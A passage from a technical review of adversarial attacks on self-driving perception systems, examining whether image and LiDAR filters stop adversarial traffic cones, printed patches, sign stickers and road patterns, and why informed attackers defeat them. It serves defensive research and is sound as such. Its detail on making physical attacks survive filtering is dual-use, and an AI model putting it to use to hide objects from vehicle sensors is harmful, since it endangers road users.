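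The first of the four autoencoders has the design that Meng and Chen's MagNet used for 32-by-32-pixel images. The other three add one, two and three pooling layers respectively, which average neighbouring values to compress the image into a smaller internal code. The team trained all four on KITTI images, which should have helped the autoencoders because the test scenes also came from KITTI.

JPEG and the autoencoders work only on images, but they could still stop the attack. The attack has to fool both the camera and the LiDAR, so a filter that restored the camera's view of the cone would be enough.

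### How the score combines two sensors

A cone, whether ordinary or adversarial, counts as detected if either network finds it, so the attack succeeds only if both miss it. With median smoothing, the benign detection rate, B, stayed at 100% and the detection rate under attack, A, was 34%, so the raw and corrected attack success rates are both 66%.

This rule can overstate how well a filter works, because a real vehicle has to merge the two lists of detections into one and may discard an object that only one sensor reports. Cao and colleagues point out that their attack success rate is therefore a lower bound for any particular fusion rule. This makes 34% an upper bound on how often the complete system would have noticed the cone with smoothing switched on.

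The benign detection rate can also make a defence look better than it is, because it counts a cone as detected if either network finds it. If heavy smoothing made the camera network miss every ordinary cone while the LiDAR network still found them all, the rate would be 100%, even though the vehicle could no longer detect cones by camera. A finding that benign detection was unaffected therefore doesn't establish that each network still worked on its own.

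Cao and colleagues don't report the two networks separately, so the source of the 34% is also unclear. One network may have recovered the cone in all 34% of scenes while the other never did. If instead the two recovered it equally often and independently, each would have found it in only about 19% of scenes, because 0.81 × 0.81 is about 0.66. The difference matters for improving the defence, because if all the benefit came from the camera, smoothing the LiDAR scan would be pointless and might do harm.

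The rule makes sense for Apollo, whose camera and LiDAR networks run separately. It doesn't apply to systems that merge the two kinds of data inside one neural network, because an attack on one sensor can corrupt the joint result. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) reports attacks on six such models and one camera-only model, with a patch that affects only the camera. The patch cut the average mAP of the seven models from 0.824 to 0.353.

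### How success changed with filter strength

As filtering became stronger, the attack success rate eventually rose for all four filters, though for some it fell first. Cao and colleagues suggest that mild filtering disrupts the adversarial shape, while heavy filtering leaves both networks unable to detect any cone.

The undefended rate was already 100%, so the rate could rise only after a filter had brought it below 100%. Every filter must therefore have recovered some cones at some setting. Where the rate rose from the mildest tested setting onward, that setting was the best, and a milder one might have done better.

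The explanation for the rise can't be complete for JPEG and the autoencoders. They don't change the LiDAR scan, so the LiDAR network receives the same data at JPEG quality 10 as it does without a filter. It still misses the adversarial cone in every scene, so the attack success rate equals the camera network's miss rate, which does climb back towards 100% as the image gets worse. But the LiDAR network also still detects every ordinary cone it detected before, so the benign detection rate can't fall below the LiDAR network's rate on unfiltered scans.

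For the image-only filters, a high benign detection rate is weak evidence that a setting is harmless, because compression at quality 10 could make the camera network nearly useless and still barely change that rate.

Median smoothing reduced the attack's success rate the most, to 66%. Bit-depth reduction, JPEG and the autoencoders therefore left the attack working in at least about two thirds of scenes, even at their best settings. These results fit the attack reasonably well, because a displaced surface changes the cone's outline and shading over areas several pixels wide, and the smallest JPEG and rounding steps are designed to preserve such changes. The median filter is the only one of the four defences that directly replaces a value with one typical of its surroundings, in both the image and the scan.

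### What rounding does to a LiDAR scan

Bit-depth reduction has a clear meaning for images, where every value lies between 0 and 255. A LiDAR point has three coordinates in metres and an intensity, each stored as a 32-bit number. Cao and colleagues apply the same rounding formula to all four values. The formula assumes values between 0 and 1, but they don't state how they scaled the coordinates to that range.

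Rounding a coordinate with range R to i bits leaves positions spaced R ÷ (2^i − 1) apart, or R ÷ 31 at 5 bits. The table shows the spacing for a range of 100 metres, which might suit the forward direction, and for 5 metres, which might suit height. The last column shows the result of applying the formula directly to coordinates in metres, without scaling.

| Bits | Spacing, 100 m range | Spacing, 5 m range | Spacing, unscaled metres |
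|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 m | 16 cm | 3.2 cm |
| 4 | 6.7 m | 33 cm | 6.7 cm |
| 3 | 14.3 m | 71 cm | 14.3 cm |
| 2 | 33.3 m | 1.7 m | 33.3 cm |
| 1 | 100 m | 5 m | 1 m |

With a 100-metre range, even the mildest setting moves the points of a half-metre cone onto a single position or onto two that are more than 3 metres apart. The points of cars and pedestrians would merge in the same way. The LiDAR network would probably be unable to detect objects even at this setting, so the experiment would in effect have tested only the rounding of the camera image.

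Rounding in unscaled metres is a much more sensible test, because the 3.2 cm spacing is close to the size of the adversarial shifts. Rounding to 5 bits might then erase some of the shifts and still leave a recognisable cone. The grid spacing differs by a factor of 100 between the two readings, so whether the experiment is a useful test of rounding LiDAR data depends on which is correct. With scaled coordinates, a 5-bit grid would be as fine as 2 cm only if the range were at most 62 cm, barely wider than the cone.

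### Compared with retraining the camera network

Cao and colleagues also tried two defences that change the detector. Baidu has not released the training data for Apollo's networks, so they retrained a different camera network, YOLOv3, and left Apollo's LiDAR network unchanged. They also used a different object, a bench measuring 1.5 metres in its largest dimension. Without a defence, the attack on this combination also succeeded every time.

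| Defence | Object | Camera network | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | Traffic cone | Apollo 5.5 | 66% |
| Data augmentation | Bench | YOLOv3 | 69% |
| Two-step adversarial training | Bench | YOLOv3 | 95% |

Data augmentation means mixing adversarial examples into the ordinary training images. The team labelled each adversarial bench with the box that the detector gave to an ordinary bench in the same place. The result looks almost the same as for median smoothing, and the 3-point gap is not meaningful because the objects and networks were different.

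The retrained network still found the ordinary bench every time, but it did much worse on other objects, with mAP on a general test set dropping from 44% to 32%. For median smoothing, the team measured detection of the ordinary cone but did not report mAP, so a similar loss could have gone unnoticed. The ordinary cone was also an easy case, because the team had chosen scenes in which the unfiltered system always found it. Detecting a distant pedestrian or a thin post after smoothing would be a harder test.

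Adversarial training did much worse, and Cao and colleagues give a believable reason. Each training example requires a new attack, which involves rendering the object and running it through two networks. To save time, they gave the attack only two optimisation steps from a random starting point, while the real attack takes about 1,000, so the network was probably never trained on a strong adversarial bench. Training converged after about 83 passes through the data, and the team continued for more than 900 without improvement. The 95% is evidence against this shortcut, but we can infer little from it about adversarial training with a full-strength attack.

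### How far the 66% can be trusted

Cao and colleagues give no separate number of scenes for the filter tests. They used only 20 scenes to check how sensitive the attack is to its own settings, but 20 single trials can't produce 66%, because every result would be a multiple of 5%. If the filter tests used all 100 scenes, the 95% confidence interval around 66% runs from about 56% to 75%. With 50 scenes, it would run from about 52% to 78%. In either case, the reduction from 100% is clearly real.

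The 66% result is also the best from 25 settings across all the filters, and the best setting was chosen on the same scenes used to score it. This kind of selection tends to inflate the result a little, so smoothing would probably do slightly worse on new scenes.

A more serious problem is that the attacker knew nothing about the filter. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can bypass all four kinds of filter, and they leave testing such attacks against their own defences to future work. When they built an adversarial toy car for one pair of networks and tried it on another, it still succeeded about 75% of the time. The cone succeeded 66% of the time against median smoothing, so the filter hindered it only slightly more than switching to a different known detector hindered the toy car. Such a switch would not count as a defence against an attacker who could find out about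 it.

The attack may have been weak even for one that did not account for the defence. As described, the search stops once the networks no longer detect the cone. The resulting cone may therefore score just below the detection threshold, where a slight change from a filter could push it back above. Sharma and Chen found this weakness in the attacks used in early tests of feature squeezing, and a cone optimised to score further below the threshold might survive median smoothing.

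An informed attacker would include a median filter in the search. This needs only a modest change to the software, but the search might need some tuning to work well. In the 20-scene sensitivity test, changing a single search setting tenfold reduced the attack's success rate to between 45% and 75% in five of ten cases. An adaptive test without careful tuning could easily make smoothing look more effective than it is.

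The study also has some evidence on whether the attacker would run out of room to adapt, and it mostly favours the attacker:

| Largest shift along each axis | Attack success rate, no defence |
|---|---|
| 2 cm | 100% |
| 1 cm | 93% |
| 0.5 cm | 76% |

The attack succeeded in 93% of scenes with only 1 cm of the 2 cm allowance, which suggests that an attacker using the full allowance would have some left for overcoming a filter.

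The 2 cm limit isn't hard either. Cao and colleagues showed pictures of four cones to 105 people with driving experience, and about 60% judged the adversarial cone to be a valid traffic cone, roughly the same share as for the ordinary one. Fewer accepted the two ordinary cones with broken shapes. Damaged cones are common on roads, so an attacker could probably bend the shape further without arousing suspicion. The conjecture that physical limits protect filtered detectors against shapes is still open, but these figures count against it at the strengths tested here.

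### From rendered frames to a real approach

All the filter results come from cones rendered into recordings. The team also printed objects and scanned them with a real LiDAR, but did not apply a filter to the resulting recordings.

Scanning a real object could change the result. In *AE-Morpher*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared the point clouds that attackers design with those a LiDAR captures from the printed object, and found that they often differ considerably. The optimised changes are at the corner points, but most laser beams hit the faces between them. A small error in placing the object moves every hit, and on a jagged surface these small movements cause large changes in the measured distance.

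This should affect MSF-ADV less than many attacks, because its renderer already calculates where the beams meet the faces, and the penalty on uneven shifts keeps the surface smooth. Still, if real scanning weakens the pattern somewhat, a filter might have less to remove, and 66% could be too pessimistic.

However, the remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose would probably make the object more resistant to smoothing. They keep only the most important corner points and rebuild the object from flat faces, which spreads each effective change over a wider area. A median filter removes isolated deviations but mostly preserves broad ones. In their tests of an ornament that hides a car from LiDAR, the rebuilt objects raised the success rate by 38.64% on average, and an attacker could cut them from cardboard for less than $15. Nobody appears to have tested whether they survive smoothing better.

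Detecting the cone in a single frame also differs from detecting it over a whole drive. Cao and colleagues ran the undefended Apollo system in a simulator at 30 km/h. The car hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs, because both networks missed it in every frame, and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. They did not repeat the drive with smoothing, though repeated frames might help the defence a great deal. If each frame gave an independent 34% chance of detection, the chance of missing the cone in ten consecutive frames would be only 1.6%.

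But successive frames show the same cone on the same road, so they aren't independent. The 66% comes from different scenes, apparently with a separately optimised cone in each. About a third of the cones may become visible as soon as the filter is on, while the rest stay hidden until the car reaches them. The chance of a cone staying hidden throughout an approach could therefore be anywhere from under 2% to 66%, and only a test on continuous recordings could narrow that range.

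Cao and colleagues conclude that the best filter leaves the attack usable in practice. On the project's website, they advise companies to combine more sensors, such as extra cameras and LiDARs mounted at different positions, and perhaps radar. Their advice there does not include filtering. By May 2021 they had told 31 companies about the attack, and 19 had replied, most of them saying they were still investigating.

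### Later work

No later study seems to have repeated the test of filters on both sensors. The closest follow-up is *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Wang, 2024), by a member of the original team. It reprints the cone study and adds a similar test for ControlLoc, a patch attack that makes a vehicle's tracking software misplace an object. The new test varies the strength of five input transformations and plots attack success against mAP. Using mAP is a clear improvement over checking whether one easy object is still detected, because it would reveal the kind of general loss that data augmentation caused. But ControlLoc attacks only the camera, so the test can't show what happens when the same adversarial shape attacks both sensors.

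*BadFusion* (2024) applies filters to a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data. The attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with the training data so that the trained network gives wrong outputs whenever a chosen trigger pattern appears in the image. Adding noise of up to 10 levels out of 255 left the attack success rate at 94.94%, and JPEG compression at 60% quality left it at 94.98%. Neither filter did much against the backdoor, but this is weak evidence about adversarial objects, which have to exploit weaknesses in a normally trained network rather than a response that was deliberately trained into it.

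In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) also used MSF-ADV as a baseline against two newer detectors, the camera detector YOLOv10x and the fusion detector MambaFusion. They list success rates of 18.6% against the camera detector, 44.2% against the fusion detector and 20.9% against both at once. The last figure can't be right if all three come from the same trials, because any object that both detectors miss is also missed by the camera detector. At most, the results suggest that MSF-ADV succeeds much less often against current detectors than its original rate of 100%. That doesn't make current detectors safe, since the paper's own attack hid its object from both in 64% of trials. Li and colleagues did not test any filters.

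Anyone repeating the 2021 filter test would have to rebuild part of it, because the instructions for the public code, *MSF-ADV* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), cover generating and evaluating adversarial objects but do not mention the defences. Their example command also sets the largest shift to 0.2, while the paper's settings give 0.02. If both numbers are in metres, someone who copied the example would allow shifts of 20 cm instead of 2 cm and test the filters against a far more distorted cone.

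## Whether physical patterns survive smoothing and compression of camera images

The traffic cone fooled the camera through its shape, but most physical attacks on cameras use a flat printed pattern. Filtering the whole image is a plausible defence against these patterns only if the harmful part is fine enough for a filter to remove. Non-adaptive tests are useful because they can at least show that a filter fails.

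Faint digital noise often fails to survive. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), a standard attack on an image classifier, ResNet50, was a threat only at the two lightest JPEG settings, qualities 75 and 95. (Once the attack took JPEG into account, no quality level was a successful defence.)

A visible pattern can be much harder to remove. *FIGhost* (2025) describes an attack that uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs. With JPEG compression, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 97% on YOLOv11, almost exactly the same as without compression. The paper attributes this to the ink not relying on tiny changes to pixels. But this attack is a backdoor, like the one in *BadFusion*, so it is only weak evidence about ordinary adversarial patterns.

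### Why attackers end up with coarse patterns

Suppose an attacker designs a patch 300 pixels wide, and it is 60 pixels wide in the camera image when someone wears it. Each image pixel then blends a block of 5 by 5 patch pixels. A checkerboard of single black and white patch pixels turns almost flat grey, while squares 25 patch pixels wide are still 5 image pixels wide and keep their contrast. Distance therefore smooths the pattern before any defence is applied. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley and colleagues identify this blending as a cause of weaker attacks.

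Expectation over Transformation (EOT) accounts for the loss of image detail during optimisation. Bagley and colleagues randomly vary the patch's rotation, size, brightness and contrast, and add noise. Detail that works only at full size helps in few of these views, so larger shapes improve the attack more.

An attacker who optimises a pattern to work from 5 to 15 metres away also partly prepares it for a light blur. Averaging over a window three pixels wide removes roughly as much of the pattern's detail as tripling the viewing distance. The two are not equivalent, because distance also makes the person wearing the patch smaller in the image, and a filter does not.

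The penalty on abrupt colour changes pushes in the same direction. Bagley and colleagues minimise

L = L_obj + 2.5 · TV, where TV = Σ √( (p_ij − p_i+1,j)² + (p_ij − p_i,j+1)² )

L_obj is the detector's highest confidence that an object is present, and p_ij is the value of the patch pixel in row i and column j. If black is 0 and white is 1, every pixel in a single-pixel checkerboard adds 1.41 to TV. With squares 10 pixels wide, only pixels along the squares' edges add to TV, and the average per pixel drops to 0.19. The coarse pattern has the same contrast but about a seventh of the penalty.

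Bagley and colleagues go further by building the patch from superpixels, small cells of uniform colour. An algorithm groups nearby pixels of similar colour and gives each group its average colour, and the attack adjusts both the colours and the boundaries. The total variation penalty alone favours gradual fades, whereas these cells have flat interiors and hard edges. Median smoothing largely preserves both, so the patch should be difficult to smooth away. Earlier attacks on classifiers had already used superpixels to resist image-processing defences.

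### Why some patterns may still be brittle

However, Bagley and colleagues expect a finer pattern, with more superpixels, to make an attack more effective but less robust, so an attacker has a reason to keep some fine detail. A filter might remove enough of that detail to weaken the attack. The superpixel method would also be unnecessary if EOT and the total variation penalty already produced patches that kept their full strength at every size.

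EOT protects a pattern only against the kinds of change it includes. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from face recognition, in which the defence combined views from randomly moving cameras. This cut the success rate of patches optimised for changes in the flat image, such as rotation and lighting, from 100% to about 5%. Patches optimised over 3D viewpoints still succeeded 77% of the time. An attacker could also leave out the effect of a filter, and the robot-arm patch that Tae and Lee tested lost almost all its effect on most tasks under strong JPEG compression.

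Printed patches don't always have this weakness. *ARMOR* (2026) compares digital and printed patches against a detector that finds cars from above. The printed patch had lower resolution and reflected the surrounding light, but it was nearly as effective, reducing the undefended detector's confidence to 0.01. A patch's appearance isn't a reliable guide to its fragility either, since Zheng and colleagues found little difference in high-frequency content between natural-looking patches and others. Each pattern therefore has to be tested to find out whether a filter removes it.

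### Stop signs with digital noise and sticker patterns

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the same filters against digital noise and a sticker attack. They configured the YOLOv8 detector to detect only stop signs. The digital noise included Auto-PGD, a stronger, repeated version of FGSM, and Gaussian noise, which is random rather than optimised. The sticker attack, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), confines its pattern to the sign's surface, optimises it over varied viewing conditions and penalises colours that don't print well.

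The table gives mAP50, the average precision when a correct box needs an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Treatment | Gaussian noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.49% | 72.65% | 95.09% | 88.97% |
| Median smoothing | 94.64% | 85.49% | 98.84% | 89.54% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 70.17% | 74.04% | 93.82% | 88.97% |
| Randomisation | 82.95% | 75.58% | 93.37% | 87.39% |
| Diffusion repair | 99.45% | 97.81% | 99.50% | 93.74% |

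Median smoothing raises the score by 24 points under Gaussian noise and 13 under FGSM, but by only about half a point under RP2. Bit-depth reduction does not change the RP2 score, and randomisation lowers it.

RP2 did limited damage, which left less to recover, but that can't fully explain why median smoothing helped so little. The detector's score on clean signs was probably about 99.5%, judging by the best repaired images and by retrained versions of the same detector. If so, RP2 lowered the score by about 10.5 points, and median smoothing recovered around 5% of that loss, compared with roughly 83% under Gaussian noise and 48% under FGSM. Auto-PGD lowered the score by only about 4 points, and median smoothing recovered most of that.

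With median smoothing, the share of signs found under RP2 fell from 83.77% to 83.56%, so the small gain in mAP50 does not mean that the detector recovered signs the attack had hidden. Bit-depth reduction also left precision and recall unchanged to two decimal places, which is plausible for a high-contrast pattern.

The comparison supports the coarse-pattern argument, but it is not a physical test, because Chen and colleagues applied the attacks to dataset images and don't report printing them. The table gives only one result for each filter, so it is unclear from the table whether a wider smoothing window would have removed the RP2 pattern. RP2 also reduced the score less than random noise did, so it poorly represents the patches that hide almost every object.

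Diffusion repair did better than the filters in every column. It uses a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images. It alternates between removing noise and pulling the result back towards the received image, which should replace unusual detail with something more ordinary. Its lowest score was under RP2, where it recovered nearly half of the estimated loss. It took 1 to 2 seconds per image, while the simple filters took about 20 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres in 1 to 2 seconds, so Chen and colleagues reasonably call the delay unacceptable.

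They also tested the filters on Supercombo, a network in the driver-assistance system OpenPilot that estimates the distance to the car ahead. CAP-Attack, which changed the pixels around that car, produced an average error of 29.62 metres at distances under 20 metres. Median smoothing reduced the error to 25.55 metres and bit-depth reduction to 28.17. Randomisation cut it to 4.73 metres, but it seems to have removed the attack's influence by ruining much of the distance estimate. With Gaussian noise, which was almost harmless on its own, randomisation raised the error from 0.30 metres to 4.51. Beyond 60 metres, it also made the network underestimate the distance by 21 to 24 metres on average, whatever the attack.

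### Varying filter strength against a dirty road patch

Testing each filter at a single setting doesn't show whether stronger filtering would have worked. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) varied the settings of five input transformations, but for lane centring rather than object detection. The attacker prints a pattern on what looks like a dirty road repair, and the pattern makes OpenPilot misjudge the shape of the lane and steer out of it. The pattern uses only shades of grey and has to be darker than the lane lines, so the attacker has less contrast to work with than on a colour poster.

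| Transformation | Settings, from mildest to strongest |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 1 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits |
| Added Gaussian noise | Standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.1, for pixel values between −1 and 1 |
| Median smoothing | Windows 5, 10, 15 and 20 pixels wide |
| Autoencoder reformation | Four networks with different amounts of compression |

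Sato and colleagues used 80 scenarios from recorded drives. An attack succeeded if it pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react. The benign success rate was the share of scenarios in which the car stayed in its lane when the filter was on and there was no attack.

Every transformation reduced the attack's success at some setting, but those settings also made the car leave its lane in some ordinary scenarios. At settings where the car stayed in its lane in every ordinary scenario, the attack still succeeded in 99–100% of the 80 scenarios, failing in at most one.

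This result is worse for filters than it first appears, because the attack needs to work over many frames. OpenPilot can change the steering angle by only 1.25 degrees per camera frame, which at 45 miles per hour moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. A filter could have kept the car in its lane by disrupting the pattern in enough frames, even if it failed in others.

Sato and colleagues suggest that the filters fail because their designers had invisible digital changes in mind. The task may also contribute. Lane lines are thin, and the network receives an image of only 512 by 256 pixels, so median smoothing may erase distant lane lines before it removes the broader stains on the patch. A detector for nearby cars or pedestrians doesn't depend on such thin features and might tolerate stronger filtering. The sweep is therefore good evidence that a coarse pattern can survive mild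 filters, but weaker evidence about how strong a filter an object detector could use.

The filter tests used patches rendered into the recorded drives. In a separate test at one-twelfth scale, Sato and colleagues printed the patch and viewed it through OpenPilot's camera. Without the patch, the system output a steering angle of 0.9 degrees to the right. With it, the angle was 20 to 26 degrees to the left under all 12 lighting conditions and from all 45 camera positions. The pattern therefore survives printing and a real lens. The camera's automatic exposure probably helped, since it kept the images at similar brightness in all but the two darkest conditions.

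### JPEG and gradient smoothing on simulated cars

Yang and colleagues used JPEG and LGS as baselines in tests of their defence, which moves the camera and combines successive views. They tried to hide simulated cars from YOLOv5n by putting patches on the cars' sides that covered a quarter of the bounding box in the first view. One set of images came from EG3D, a network that generates cars from different angles, and the other from the CARLA driving simulator. All four attacks optimised their patches over 3D viewpoints. Three (EoT, SIB and UAP) produce noisy patterns, while AdvCaT produces a camouflage-like mosaic.

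The figures are average precision over a range of IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter than mAP50.

| Images | Defence | No attack | EoT | SIB | UAP | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EG3D | None | 88.55% | 9.06% | 17.30% | 20.29% | 28.38% |
| EG3D | JPEG | 88.40% | 11.78% | 12.46% | 13.11% | 30.20% |
| EG3D | LGS | 87.81% | 43.15% | 34.26% | 10.01% | 57.31% |
| CARLA | None | 80.97% | 28.47% | 28.61% | 35.85% | 38.87% |
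| CARLA | JPEG | 81.57% | 36.50% | 35.80% | 34.66% | 37.28% |
| CARLA | LGS | 80.32% | 74.73% | 72.64% | 57.76% | 51.34% |

JPEG compression never raised AP under attack by more than about 8 points, and it lowered AP in four of the eight cases. Yang and colleagues used quality 75, which is light compression. Their table shows that light JPEG is not a useful defence against these patches, but it includes no results for heavier compression.

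LGS did much better, and in CARLA its results fit the coarse-pattern argument. It recovered 88% of the AP lost to EoT's noisy patch but only 30% of the AP lost to AdvCaT's mosaic. On the EG3D images, LGS instead gave its best result against AdvCaT, while against UAP's noisy patch the detector did worse with LGS than with no defence. LGS measures each gradient relative to the sharpest edge in the image, so it could suppress a patch in one scene and miss the same patch in another, which may explain part of this reversal. A pattern's noisy or camouflage-like appearance doesn't reliably predict whether LGS will remove its effect.

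Yang and colleagues' own defence kept AP at 82–83% in CARLA under all four attacks. Extra views seem to have helped far more than cleaning a single image, although a car cannot always position its camera to get them.

### How photographed stickers react to different changes

*Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence from real stickers. Its system, VisionGuard, flags suspicious images instead of cleaning them. Like feature squeezing, it compares a classifier's outputs for the original image and a transformed copy. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but not VisionGuard.

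The team put black and white RP2 stickers on stop, yield and speed-limit signs and photographed the signs with varied distance, angle and lighting. The dataset has 4,007 adversarial images and 2,645 clean ones. The two sign classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, take images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that the transformation changes the classifier's output more for a random adversarial image than for a random clean one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

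| Transformation | Stickers, LISA-CNN | Stickers, GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 92 | 66.37% | 86.21% |
| Brightness raised to 200 | 89.43% | 97.81% |
| Rotation by 5 degrees | 78.18% | 90.76% |
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 75.13% | 94.00% |
| Shrinking to 28 pixels | 51.32% | 33.34% |

For digital attacks on ImageNet photographs, the same JPEG setting scored between 85.6% and 99.8%, and Kantaros and colleagues report that rotation worked poorly. For the stickers, changing the brightness worked best on both classifiers. The team explains that raising the brightness makes the black stickers less visible. The rotations in the table also beat JPEG for the stickers.

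These stickers were also brittle in other ways. LISA-CNN classified only 3.7% of the altered stop signs as "speed limit 35", the attacker's target, and small changes in the stickers' size or position affected the result. The attack still reduced the classifier's accuracy on stop signs from 78% to 36%.

So a physical pattern can be fragile without containing fine detail. That offers some hope for defences that change brightness or viewpoint, but little for smoothing and compression. A change that exposes an attack doesn't necessarily repair the image. Using brightness changes to expose attacks also produced many false positives on LISA-CNN, where a threshold that caught 80% of adversarial images flagged 19% of clean ones.

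Shrinking is the closest of these changes to viewing a sign from further away. On LISA-CNN it affected ordinary and stickered signs about equally, and on GTSRB-CNN it usually affected the ordinary signs more. This is consistent with the stickers forming a coarse pattern that survives shrinking better than some of the sign's own detail, but shrinking also put a black border around each image, which could have disturbed the classifiers. The JPEG result is limited because the sticker tests used compression no heavier than quality 92, which is very light.

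## Whether filtering LiDAR points protects detectors

Printed patterns barely change a LiDAR scan, so an attacker has to alter an object's shape or put extra objects near it to fool a LiDAR detector. Filtering the scan could help if the attack depends on exact point positions that ordinary detection doesn't need. But most published tests of LiDAR filters use points that a program has moved, deleted or added, and a filter can undo those changes far more easily than it can undo the effect of a solid object's shape.

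### Why image filters do not carry over

Median smoothing works on images because every pixel has neighbours at fixed distances. LiDAR beams spread apart with distance, so the points on a surface get sparser. KITTI's scanner spaces its beams about 0.4 degrees apart vertically. With a horizontal spacing of 0.2 degrees, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide returns about 350 points at 10 metres but only about 14 at 50 metres. A filter that takes the median of a point and its ten nearest neighbours would cover a small part of the nearby person's coat. On the distant person, it would cover most of the body and pull the points towards the middle.

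Many detectors also average the points already. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, explain that most detectors that divide space into small boxes, called voxels, begin by giving each voxel the mean position of its points:

f = (1 ÷ N) · Σ p_i

Here N is the number of points in the voxel and p_i is the position of each point. If a voxel holds four points and an attacker moves one of them by 4 cm, the mean moves by only 1 cm. Light smoothing before such a detector therefore adds little. At long range a voxel often holds a single point, and then the averaging has no effect.

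Voxels also make attacks harder to optimise. Every point in a voxel gets the same gradient, and a point that moves far enough lands in a different voxel, a change the gradient doesn't capture. When Zhang, Hou and Yuan let an attack move points by up to 7 cm, the mAP of the voxel detector SECOND rose to 103% of its normal value. Reversing the direction of every step cut it to 86%.

With a 10 cm limit, the reversed attack left SECOND at 71% of its normal score, while points optimised against a different detector, PointRCNN, left it at 50%. An attack optimised against another detector shouldn't do more damage than one aimed directly at the target, so the direct attacks on voxel detectors were probably weak. The filter tests on these detectors used those same direct attacks.

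### What each filter does to points

The same study tested seven filters. The table lists their settings and the effects that follow from the geometry.

| Filter | Setting | A few extra points beside a car | A solid adversarial object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Keep 95% of points | Each has a 5% chance of removal | Loses 5% of its points, keeps its shape |
| Outlier removal | Drop points unusually far from their cluster's centre | Removed only if far from everything else | Keeps almost all its points |
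| Coordinate rounding | Nearest centimetre | Stay, within 1 cm of where they were | Keeps its shape to within 1 cm |
| Added noise | Standard deviation of 1 cm | Stay, slightly displaced | Surface becomes slightly rough |
| Rotation | 22.5 degrees | Stay in the same place relative to the car | Keeps its shape |
| Flipping | Mirror image | Stay in the mirrored place | Becomes its mirror image |
| Scaling | 2.5% larger | Stay in the same relative place | Becomes 2.5% larger |

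Rotation, flipping and scaling keep every point. The system transforms the scan x, runs the detector f and maps the boxes back, so for a rotation R the output is R⁻¹ · f(R · x). The points fall into different voxels and the network responds differently to the transformed scan, which can disrupt an attack that relies on exact positions.

Random sampling stops an attack that adds a small number of points only by chance. If the attack needs all ten of its points and sampling keeps 95% of the points in the scan, the attack survives with a probability of 0.95^10, or about 60%. A solid object with 200 returns still has about 190 after the same sampling. Outlier removal also takes little from a solid object, because each point on its surface has close neighbours, but a distant pedestrian's few scattered returns may look like outliers and be removed.

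Every return from a solid object is also a correct measurement. The scanner hits slightly different places on the surface in each sweep, so an object that works from several positions already works despite changes in which points are returned. In 2019, Cao and colleagues optimised one object for nine positions at once, and it fooled the system at those positions. Randomly removing a twentieth of the points changes the scan less than moving the object between those positions does.

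### Nine defences on eight detectors

Zhang, Hou and Yuan attacked eight detectors on KITTI and on the Waymo Open Dataset, a larger collection of driving recordings. They compared nine defences: the seven filters, data augmentation and adversarial training. The filter results below are for KITTI.

The attacks changed the recorded points digitally. One shifted points by up to 10 cm, one deleted the 2% of points with the most influence on the detector, and one added 164 points. Shifting did the most damage, cutting mAP from 72.1% to 34.5% on average. The drop varied by detector, with Voxel-RCNN falling from 74.4% to 59.7% and PointPillar from 67.2% to 4.9%.

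The table gives mAP under attack as a percentage of mAP without it, averaged over the eight detectors. In the last column, the attacker included the filter in the optimisation.

| Filter | Points deleted | Points added | Points shifted | Points shifted, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 81.9% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Rotation | 63.0% | 86.4% | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Flipping | 62.2% | 86.3% | 57.4% | 47.1% |
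| Scaling | 63.3% | 87.6% | 54.1% | 47.5% |
| Random sampling | 62.0% | 85.1% | 51.7% | 47.5% |
| Added noise | 62.2% | 84.6% | 48.5% | 45.9% |
| Coordinate rounding | 62.9% | 84.9% | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Outlier removal | 60.8% | 83.6% | 47.8% | 44.2% |

More than half of rotation's average gain against shifted points comes from one detector, PointPillar, which rises from 7% to 60%. Scaling depends on PointPillar even more, and without that detector its average gain is only 1.4 points.

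Outlier removal performed worst, although it should be the most effective filter against added points. It lowered the scores of four detectors, and nearly all of its small average gain came from PointRCNN, which improved with every filter. Rounding coordinates to the nearest centimetre, which moves a point by less than 1 cm, raised PointRCNN's score from 73% to 90%. An attack that such a small change can spoil must depend on very precise point positions, which a physical object could hardly reproduce.

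No filter did much about deleted points, which is unsurprising, since none of them puts points back.

The gains disappear against the informed attacker. PointPillar with rotation drops from 60% to 8%, and added noise and outlier removal leave the average slightly lower than it is with no filter. The attacker used EOT to account for the added noise. Zhang, Hou and Yuan conclude that simple transformations offer minimal protection once the attacker knows about them, and their results support this fairly clearly.

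The study doesn't report how the filters affect scans without an attack, so it is unclear whether the gains against non-adaptive attacks come with lower accuracy on clean scans. It also doesn't show how the filters would handle real adversarial objects. The attack program could move each point in any direction, whereas a physical surface can only change a point's distance along the laser beam. Zhang, Hou and Yuan argue that sensor errors and bad weather make shifted points plausible, but those errors are not optimised to fool a detector.

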